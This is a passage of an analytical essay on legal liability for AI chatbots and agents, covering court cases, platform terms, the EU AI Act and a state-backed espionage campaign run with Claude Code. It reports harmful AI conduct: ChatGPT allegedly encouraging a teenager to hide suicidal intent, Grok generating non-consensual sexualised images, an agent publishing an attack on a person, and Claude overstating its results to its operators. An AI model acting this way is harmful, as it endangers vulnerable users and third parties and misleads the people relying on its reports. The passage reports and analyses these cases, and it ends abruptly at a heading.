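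The best-known chatbot case fits this view. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

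In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline blamed its chatbot, which it called a separate legal entity, and argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website. The second argument is a mild version of blaming the user. The tribunal rejected both, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

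The Air Canada case shows that a deployer is likely to lose if it blames its own software when a customer relied on what the software said. But the tribunal did not have to consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a US federal appeals court applied a similar idea to agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

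Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It complained that Perplexity's assistant entered shoppers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon had sent Perplexity several letters telling it to stop (Ballard Spahr, 2026). In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts. She thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had agreed to.

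On 4 August the appeals court threw out her order, which had never taken effect, and sent the case back to the lower court. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person" and that, on these facts, the person was the shopper, not Perplexity. The lawyer McCarthy, who had called the earlier ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

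The decision makes sense for shopping. A person with an Amazon account sent a program to buy something from Amazon, and calling Perplexity a hacker for that would stretch a law against breaking into computers.

This reasoning is harder to accept when an agent does something its user did not ask for. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier, and the agent guesses a password to look at a wholesaler's private price list. If the user is always the one who gets access, the shopper broke in. But the shopper never meant to, so they committed no crime under the CFAA, and the developer has a good argument that it accessed nothing. If that argument succeeded, the wholesaler would have nobody to pursue under the CFAA. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which senators proposed in October, would partly close this gap.

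Courts may not take the reasoning that far. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges decided only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers on the facts of this case. They left open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as the one doing the accessing, and whether a developer can be liable in tort for its agent. An agent that works for 59 hours with hardly any supervision is also much less like a tool in its owner's hand than a shopping assistant is.

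### What customers agree to

Companies can use their contracts to change who pays. Since 9 October 2026, people who use the social network X have been responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf", according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026). X also requires users to give up jury trials where the law allows it, and bars them from suing as a group. A user who thinks X's own feature was at fault would therefore have to make that case individually, and probably without a jury.

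Meta's new Commercial Terms, first scheduled for 30 October 2026, are blunter. They cover businesses that advertise on Facebook, run a page there or use a WhatsApp business account. In the text quoted by The National Law Review, Meta warns that its AI features may make mistakes and states that customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" from those features and what they produce. Businesses cannot negotiate the terms, and Meta tells those that disagree to stop using its products for business.

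Meta's separate terms for AI agents that answer a business's customers require the business to indemnify Meta, which means paying Meta's losses and legal costs if someone sues over what the agent did. A shop that lost a case like Moffatt's over an agent supplied by Meta could have to compensate the customer and also cover Meta's legal costs.

Meta had already gone further on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within days of buying it in March 2026, Meta made users solely responsible for their agents' actions (*Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). The terms, as quoted in TechYes (2026), apply whether or not the agents act autonomously and "irrespective of whether such actions or omissions were intended".

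These clauses depart from the user-misconduct framing. Carmakers who blamed "the nut behind the wheel" claimed that the driver had done something wrong, but the Moltbook clause applies even to a user who did nothing wrong. It is close to strict liability, except that the company wrote the clause and put the liability on the customer.

But contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Shambaugh had agreed to nothing, so a clause like Meta's could not stop someone in his position from suing the company that supplied the agent. An indemnity can, however, require the customer to reimburse the company afterwards. The National Law Review points out that whether a court will enforce an indemnity depends on the wording, the claim and the applicable law, and advises businesses to plan as though it will.

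### Anthropic's rules on human oversight

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also makes customers responsible for a good deal, but it tells them what to do. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. When AI is used for advice or decisions about individuals in fields such as medicine, law, credit, housing and hiring, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" what it recommends before anyone relies on it or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. Customers must also tell the individual that AI was involved.

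This is wider than the earlier rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, which limited the oversight requirements to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The new version also has exceptions. For example, an insurer needs human review to refuse a claim, but not to pay one in full.

Requiring review puts the duty on someone who can carry it out. A doctor who checks a proposed dose may well catch a mistake the developer could never have found. But attention can lapse, as it did in Tempe, and a loan officer who approves two hundred recommendations a day will stop reading them carefully. Under the policy, the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result, which could make that officer a moral crumple zone.

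Anthropic's rules for machines that could injure people are better in this respect. Someone must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and limits such as those on speed and force must come from the equipment or from a controller that does not depend on the AI model. These limits still work if the person is not paying attention.

Most of what agents do falls outside these high-risk categories, and there the policy is closer to X's. Users must make sure their agents follow Anthropic's rules, which ban harassment, but publishing a blog post is not among the actions that a person must review first. If an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, published an attack like the one on Shambaugh, its owner would probably have broken the policy without skipping any required check.

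### A shop's agent, with numbers

Suppose an online shop that sells heaters uses an agent to write to its customers. The agent misreads a news story and tells everyone on the mailing list that a rival's heater catches fire, and the rival loses $60,000 in sales. If 1,000 shops use the same agent, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of an accident like this, the expected loss is $3,000 a year for each shop (5 percent of $60,000) and $3 million a year for all of them.

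The harm is the same in each version below, but the cost of preventing it changes.

| What could have been done | Yearly cost to the shop | Yearly cost to the developer, per shop | Who should pay the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop could have turned on a setting that holds mass emails for approval | $500 | $5,000 | The shop |
| The shop turned the setting on, but a bug made the agent ignore it | $40,000 | $200 | The developer |
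| Each could have prevented part of the loss | $500 | $200 | Whichever was careless, or both |
| Neither had a cheap precaution | $40,000 | $5,000 | Nobody under negligence |

In the first version, the shop could have spent $500 to avoid an expected loss of $3,000, so it was careless. The developer would have had to spend $5,000 per shop retraining the model, which is more than the expected loss. The shop should pay the full $60,000, much as Shambaugh's attacker should probably pay him.

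In the second case, the shop did what it should have. Doing more would have meant paying someone $40,000 a year to watch the agent. The developer should pay, because it could have found the bug with testing that cost $200 per shop.

The third version is probably the most realistic. Suppose better training by the developer, at $200 per shop, would cut the expected loss from $3,000 to $1,000, the shop's $500 approval setting alone would cut it to $1,200, and both together would cut it to $100. The total cost of precautions and remaining loss would be $800 with both, $1,200 with only the developer's, and $1,700 with only the shop's, so both precautions are worth taking. If the law always made the same party pay for the loss, the other would have no reason to pay for its own precaution. Holding each liable for skipping its own precaution gives both a reason to act.

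If both skipped their precautions, a jury would divide the loss, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and George McGee. The two precautions would have prevented similar amounts of loss, which suggests a roughly equal split. But the developer's precaution would have saved $10 for every dollar spent, compared with $3.60 for the shop's, so a jury could reasonably give the developer the larger share. Some American states also let a victim collect the whole award from any one of the defendants. If the shop went bankrupt in one of those states, the developer would have to pay the shop's share too.

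In the last version nobody was careless, so the rival bears the loss unless the law imposes strict liability on the shop or the developer. If the developer pays, it will add about $3,000 a year to the price of the agent, and shops that gain less than that will stop using it. The developer is usually the better one to hold liable, because it sees accidents at all 1,000 shops and is more likely to find a cheaper fix. But a careful shop would then pay the same price as a reckless one, unless the developer could tell them apart.

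If the second version also included an indemnity like Meta's, the rival would sue the developer and win, and the developer would send the bill to the shop, which could not reasonably have prevented the accident. The developer would save $200,000 by skipping the tests, and the shops and their insurers would pay about $3 million a year. Shops could switch to another supplier, but only if they knew about the bug and other suppliers offered better terms. A large retailer might get the clause removed, but a shop with six employees would not.

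### Who knows enough to be responsible

The case for holding customers responsible is that they make many of the choices that determine how much damage an agent can do. They pick the task, decide whether the agent can spend money or publish, and choose how often to check what it has done. A developer cannot know that a particular mailing list reaches a rival's customers. If developers paid for every accident, they would charge careful customers for what careless ones do, or limit agents to the safest jobs. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, they may be the only ones able to supervise the agent.

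However, customers can't inspect or retrain the model. The National Law Review objects to Meta's terms mainly because the business has the least visibility into how the model behaves. Supervision takes time, and people usually buy an agent to save time. The effects of a customer's choices can also be hard to predict. The person whose agent attacked Shambaugh had written, or let the agent write, a few lines of swagger that thousands of other people might have written without causing harm.

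Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different harms. The customer should usually pay for harm that comes from the task it assigned, the access it granted or its lack of supervision, if the developer offered a workable way to limit the agent and explained the risk. The developer should pay when the customer used the agent as instructed and the agent did something the developer could have caught in testing. A contract should not be able to reverse that for customers who had no chance to bargain.

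It is hard to prove which kind of harm occurred. In the second version of the shop example, the shop would have to show that it turned the approval setting on and that the agent ignored it, but the developer may hold the only complete logs. Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity to go on, and had to estimate odds. A court could presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses to hand over its records. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability has such a rule, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help the shop or its rival if they were companies.

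## Blaming the users of ChatGPT and Grok

Few people read a chatbot's terms of use, but companies have pointed to them after serious harm. OpenAI did so after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. X did so when people used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Adam was harmed himself, while the people who prompted Grok were harming others, and most of them must have known it.

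### What the family says about the design

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam started by asking ChatGPT homework questions, came to confide in it about his anxiety, and by March 2025 was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. His parents allege that it gave him information about ways to kill himself and encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family.

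The Raines rely mainly on product law. They plead that a design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable manner", or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. They argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, fails both tests.

The Raines say that some of ChatGPT's features kept him talking. By default, it remembered what he had told it and used that to shape later replies. It wrote as though it had feelings, flattered him, and ended replies with invitations to say more. The Raines also say that OpenAI gave the model conflicting rules. It was supposed to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant.

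The family also claims that OpenAI could have intervened but did not. They say its automated moderation flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. ChatGPT would refuse outright to reproduce a copyrighted book, but its rules on suicide only required it to "take extra care".

The comparison with copyright is weaker than it sounds, because refusing to print song lyrics does little harm, while someone who is thinking about suicide may be worse off if the conversation suddenly ends. A better design might refuse the dangerous information, keep talking and tell a parent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a later suit where the comparison fits better. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for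 her to stop taking her medicine. They want ChatGPT to refuse prescription advice as firmly as it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. A refusal would have done her little harm, because she already had a neurologist to ask.

The family's best evidence about the design may be two of OpenAI's own test results. Adam's conversations ran to hundreds of messages a day, but OpenAI first tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time, and it scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5 percent.

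### Misuse as a defence

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause of the death, the causes included Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, the Guardian). The company also cited its terms, which barred users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

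OpenAI's defence drew a hostile reaction. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* found it unbelievable that any part of that defence would rest on a breach of the terms. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

Some of this was unfair. Lawyers who answer a complaint usually list every defence they might need, because a defence they leave out can be lost. OpenAI also had arguments that did not depend on blaming Adam. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in its filing that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had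 quoted only parts of the chats.

The argument about Adam's history concerns causation and may be OpenAI's best. Courts have traditionally treated a suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to what others did earlier, though there are exceptions. A jury that accepted this argument could find for OpenAI without deciding that Adam had done anything wrong.

The misuse argument is much worse. OpenAI's terms forbade the conversation that a suicidal teenager is most likely to start, and a boy in that state is hardly able to comply. In product law, misuse can mean any use the maker did not intend, whether or not the user meant harm, but a breach of the terms is not enough for a defense. California's standard jury instruction requires the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse was therefore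 the sole cause of the harm. A user's ordinary carelessness can reduce the damages, but it does not clear the maker.

The terms work against OpenAI here, because a company cannot easily say it failed to foresee a use it had forbidden. Its moderation software also had a category for self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew while he was alive, but it makes "unforeseeable use" an implausible description of what he did.

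OpenAI could still argue that it foresaw that users would discuss suicide but not that its safeguards would fail. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. It said it had learned this over time, and the case may depend partly on when it did.

Neither side's message counts prove much. ChatGPT's more than 100 suggestions that Adam seek help show that a safeguard was working, but also that the system kept recognising danger and continued the conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family's lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, against more than 200 by Adam that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. Some of the 1,275 may be referrals to the American suicide hotline, which has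 the word in its name.

### What OpenAI changed, and where the case stands

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including notifications that warn parents when a teenager may be at risk. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name someone to be alerted, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Those tests address the gap the Raines pointed out. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app.

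There is no public evidence yet on how many people these changes have helped, but the changes do show that other designs were possible. California lets juries in strict liability cases hear about improvements a company made after the harm, while most American courts restrict such evidence.

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 others on 3 February and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping. The Raines had opposed it, as had First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. She had not agreed to any terms of use for those conversations, so OpenAI cannot say that she broke them.

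Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that by mid-October 2026, lawyers had filed four more private suits in San Francisco and expected them to join the group. No judge or jury appears to have ruled on the misuse defence.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, joining Florida, which had sued in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The misuse defence helps less against that charge, because a false claim of safety is false however a teenager uses the product. OpenAI also rated its app as suitable for children of 12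 or 13 and up, which makes it harder to argue that it did not expect users to behave like children.

### "The person holding it does"

In late December 2025, X gave its users a button for editing any picture on the site with Grok. People began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in see-through clothes, and Grok's account posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children.

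VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* traces the company's best-known defence to DogeDesigner, an account on X that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing. The post, quoted in Soap Central's *We're not kidding*, said that a pen does not decide what to write: "The person holding it does". Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer xAI, replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

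On Saturday 3 January 2026, X's safety account repeated this almost word for word. It added that X removes illegal material, suspends accounts permanently and works with the police where necessary (Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026)). Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that X offered no apology for what Grok could do. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

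X was right to blame the users. They were adults or near-adults, and a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to have it edited to undress her. All four conditions for blaming a user seem to hold, or nearly hold. Someone other than the company asked for the picture, meant to get it and could easily have refrained, and X's rules made clear that illegal images were misuse.

The comparison with uploading is less sound because it makes the picture sound like the user's alone. An uploader already has the picture that gets posted, but Grok's user had only a photograph and a request. The company's system made the new picture, and the company's own account published it. The difference matters in American law because a statute, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post but not for content that the site itself helped to create.

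Unlike a pen, Grok also had instructions about what to refuse. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that Grok's published rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to exploit children. But the rules also included instructions to "assume good intent" when users asked for pictures of young women, and not to assume the worst without evidence. The Raines complain of a similar instruction in ChatGPT.

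There are decent reasons to instruct a chatbot to trust its users. Most of them mean no harm, and a chatbot that treats everyone with suspicion is tiresome and sometimes insulting. But a company that gives this instruction has accepted the risk that some users will not deserve that trust.

### Counting the pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has fought X in court, estimated in January 2026 that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group scaled up results from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok's account had posted, so the figure for children is based on about a hundred pictures. The researchers did not look at the prompts, so they could not tell edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented people.

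The New York Times more cautiously estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million pictures Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. In the previous nine days, Grok had posted only about 300,000 pictures of any kind. The surge began after Musk, on New Year's Eve, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Musk's picture of himself was harmless, but it advertised the feature that other people were using on women who had not agreed to it.

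These numbers are a problem for the remedy X proposed. If one picture in a hundred had been illegal, investigators would have had about 30,000 cases from 11 days, many of them leading to anonymous accounts in other countries. Many of the other pictures were probably legal in the United States. The 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent covers AI fakes, but it is mainly about nudity and sexual acts. A user could humiliate a woman in front of her employer by having Grok edit her photo to show her in a string bikini, and X's warning about illegal content would not apply to that user.

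### What reduced them

On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers send requests to Grok's public account, and the number of pictures fell sharply, according to the Times. Free users could still make them in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

Five days later X said it had blocked everyone from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The Times found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Public anger and fear of prosecution may explain part of the fall in such pictures. But a refused request produces no picture even if the user still wants one, so the blocks must account for much of it.

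The fix was much less thorough outside X's public feed. After the second change, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 two weeks later. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar prompts. This is a clean test of the pen comparison, because the people and the prompts were much the same and only the product changed.

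Regulators mostly acted against the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says some of the fiercest opposition came from those two countries and the United Kingdom, and not from politicians in Congress who present themselves as defenders of children. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under its rules for large platforms, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop making such images.

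Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January to decide whether X took "appropriate steps" to protect people in the UK from illegal content. X cannot answer that question by pointing to the guilt of the person who typed the prompt. X introduced its second set of restrictions two days after Ofcom's announcement, on the day California announced its investigation, so the pressure probably helped.

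Ofcom also said in February that it could not investigate the making of illegal pictures in the separate Grok app, because Parliament wrote the law it enforces mainly for sites where users share things with one another. X's comparison with uploads fits that kind of law well, but a person using a chatbot alone doesn't upload anything.

### Sold for almost anything

Unlike a bottle of Coke, ChatGPT has no single ordinary use. OpenAI says that more than 900 million people a week use it for things like learning new skills and navigating health systems. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for nearly everything except a list of uses it forbids, so "unintended use" means little more than a breach of that list.

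A court could make two opposite mistakes here. It could treat the company's list of prohibited uses as decisive, so that the company escapes liability by forbidding every harm it can think of, including those it knows will happen every day. Or it could reason that every use of a general-purpose product is foreseeable, and hold the developer responsible for whatever anyone does with it.

A middle way is to ask what people do with the product, which AI companies are unusually well placed to know. Hugh De Haven had to study photographs of wrecked cars to learn how drivers got hurt, whereas OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers, kept Adam's messages and scored them for danger as they arrived. A use that appears in the company's logs a million times a week is foreseeable even if the terms prohibit it, but one that appears twice, after someone has spent days getting around the safeguards, may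 not be.

Under this standard, a company that studies its users' conversations can be blamed for more, because it learns more. The law would have to judge companies by what they could have learned with reasonable effort, or it would reward those that avoid looking. Reading people's conversations about their mental health also intrudes on their privacy.

Another difficulty is that the user helps to make the output. What ChatGPT wrote to Adam in April depended partly on what he had told it over the previous months. A carmaker can defend itself by showing that the owner modified the car after buying it. OpenAI would have trouble with that argument, because ChatGPT's responses changed through ordinary use of a feature that OpenAI had switched on by default, and the product never left the company's control.

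OpenAI made a more radical argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University the year before. It argued that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", as Field (2026) put it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument has some merit, because information in a book does not usually make the book a defective product, and courts have been wary of treating words like physical products. But in May 2025 another federal judge in Florida had already drawn a workable distinction, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's death. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Much of the Raines' complaint concerns design, including memory, flattery and the missing alerts.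 The most painful part, what ChatGPT wrote to their son, is harder to classify.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tries to define these ideas. An AI system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, its technical documents and its advertising. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". (A provider, in the Act, is roughly what this subject calls a developer.)

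Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Informing the people who will operate the system comes last in the Act's list of measures. Ralph Nader similarly argued that carmakers should design safer cars instead of relying on drivers to be careful.

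All of this depends on a system's intended purpose. A system is usually high-risk because its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list, and providers seldom intend general chatbots for those uses. If an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the Act can treat the employer as the provider and give it a provider's duties. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a teenager who uses the chatbot unmodified.

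The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines by their ability to do a wide range of tasks. Their providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

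Foreseeability still matters under these rules, because systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole. But the rules don't treat misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, since there is no intended purpose to depart from. A company therefore cannot simply excuse a harmful use by calling it unintended. However, the rules are about large-scale harm. One boy's death would not count as systemic, though a failure in a million conversations a week might.

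Another part of the Act could apply more directly to a case like Adam's. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability and distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if the provider did not intend it. Lawyers could dispute whether flattering a lonely teenager counts as exploiting him.

### "Blame the doer, not the tool"

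Many people with no financial stake in an AI company think this lets users off too lightly. In *We shouldn't blame AI for the stupid things that people do*, Ingram compares a chatbot to a hammer, which can build a house or kill someone. He recalls news stories that blamed Craigslist, the classified ads site, for thefts and murders because the criminals had found their victims there, and asks whether anyone would have blamed the telephone company.

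Ingram applies this even to a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He argues that the user was already in distress, chose to take the conversation as advice to die, and might have done the same after talking to an ex-girlfriend. Ingram does accept that companies should train chatbots to recognise suicidal thinking.

He also concedes a good deal when he says it seems odd to blame an intermediary "unless they could have anticipated the eventual outcome", since that exception is almost the foreseeability test. His example of someone who drowns using a child's inflatable bath toy as a life preserver also weakens his argument. He presents it as absurd to expect a warning, but American safety standards require makers of inflatable water toys to print one because people make that mistake.

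The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a better version of the argument, which The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so Ng argues that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. This is a fair defence for a developer that sells a bare model to thousands of other businesses, and a strong one when a user has downloaded a model and retrained it to cause harm. The Argument accepts the point about retraining but replies that nearly everyone uses these models through the company that made them, in products shaped by thousands of its decisions. ChatGPT with its memory and Grok with its edit button are finished products, like the blender in Ng's example.

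Blaming companies need not excuse users, though this is the main worry of those who defend the tool view. Blame is not a fixed amount to be shared out, so someone who asked Grok to undress a colleague in a photo is no less guilty because Grok should have refused. Likewise, George McGee remained mostly to blame for the crash in Key Largo after the jury found fault with Tesla.

The worry has some force, however, when it comes to public attention. Maitra and colleagues argue that public debate has limited room, so talk of individual responsibility crowds out talk of systemic causes. If they are right, talk of systemic causes probably crowds out talk of individual responsibility too. In January 2026, far more headlines were about Musk than about the people who typed the prompts, and a woman who knew which of her acquaintances had done it might reasonably have wanted the police to visit that man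 as well.

Altman told the US Senate in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them "to be responsible with the tool". That is a reasonable policy for most adults, and a chatbot that treated every medical question as an emergency would be useless to the people who most need a quick answer. Similarly, according to The Argument, if companies were liable for every piece of medical advice, their chatbots would stop giving it, including the advice to go to hospital at once. But Adam was 16, and nobody had decided that he could be trusted in that way. OpenAI had not built anything that treated him differently from an adult.

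The Florida State University suits will test the tool view on facts more favorable to it. The user there was a gunman, and OpenAI argues that a chatbot should not be liable when a criminal uses factual information. If anybody could have looked up those facts, the comparison with a telephone or a library is strong. It is weaker if his messages made his intentions plain, because OpenAI, unlike a pen maker, could read what he wrote before he acted.

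## Spies who used Claude to break into other organisations

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that some of its customers were using its model, Claude, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), these customers belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

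The spies built a system that gave tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of each intrusion. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They picked the targets, and they gave approval before Claude exploited the weaknesses it had found, used stolen logins to go further into a network, or took data out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

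Claude often overstated what it had found. It sometimes reported logins that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the spies had to check its results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### Doubts about the evidence

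The figure of 80 to 90 percent seems to cover only the attacks themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the system that handed Claude its tasks, and that people did that. He thinks the same work would have taken about ten people without AI, so AI saved a lot of labour, but the operation was far from fully autonomous. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

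Outside researchers mostly complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations find out whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that existing security tools could already detect the methods. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with companies and research labs. This helps some defenders but does not let the public check the account.

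Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks Claude really sped up and which the spies could have done as well with standard tools. This doubt matters most for judging Anthropic because it concerns uplift, how much an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If the uplift was small, the spies would probably have got into the same few organisations without Claude, and Anthropic's part in the harm would be small too.

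The public evidence for Chinese involvement is also thin. SC Media notes that Anthropic did not explain how it identified the group, and that no government agency had publicly supported its claim. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and the spies expected to avoid detection for a while.

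TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some critics suspected a sales pitch. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. LeCun also had an interest, since he worked for a competitor. Anthropic got attention for its product's capabilities, but it also had to report that hackers had got round its safeguards.

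MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus". That is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, but the rest of the entry follows Anthropic's account so closely that it probably adds no independent evidence. No government seems to have publicly confirmed the story, but the critics mostly dispute how impressive the campaign was and how much of it Anthropic has shown. Murray found it unsurprising that hackers used Claude this way, and few of the critics doubt that they did, which is nearly all we need to know to discuss who is to blame.

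### How common it has become

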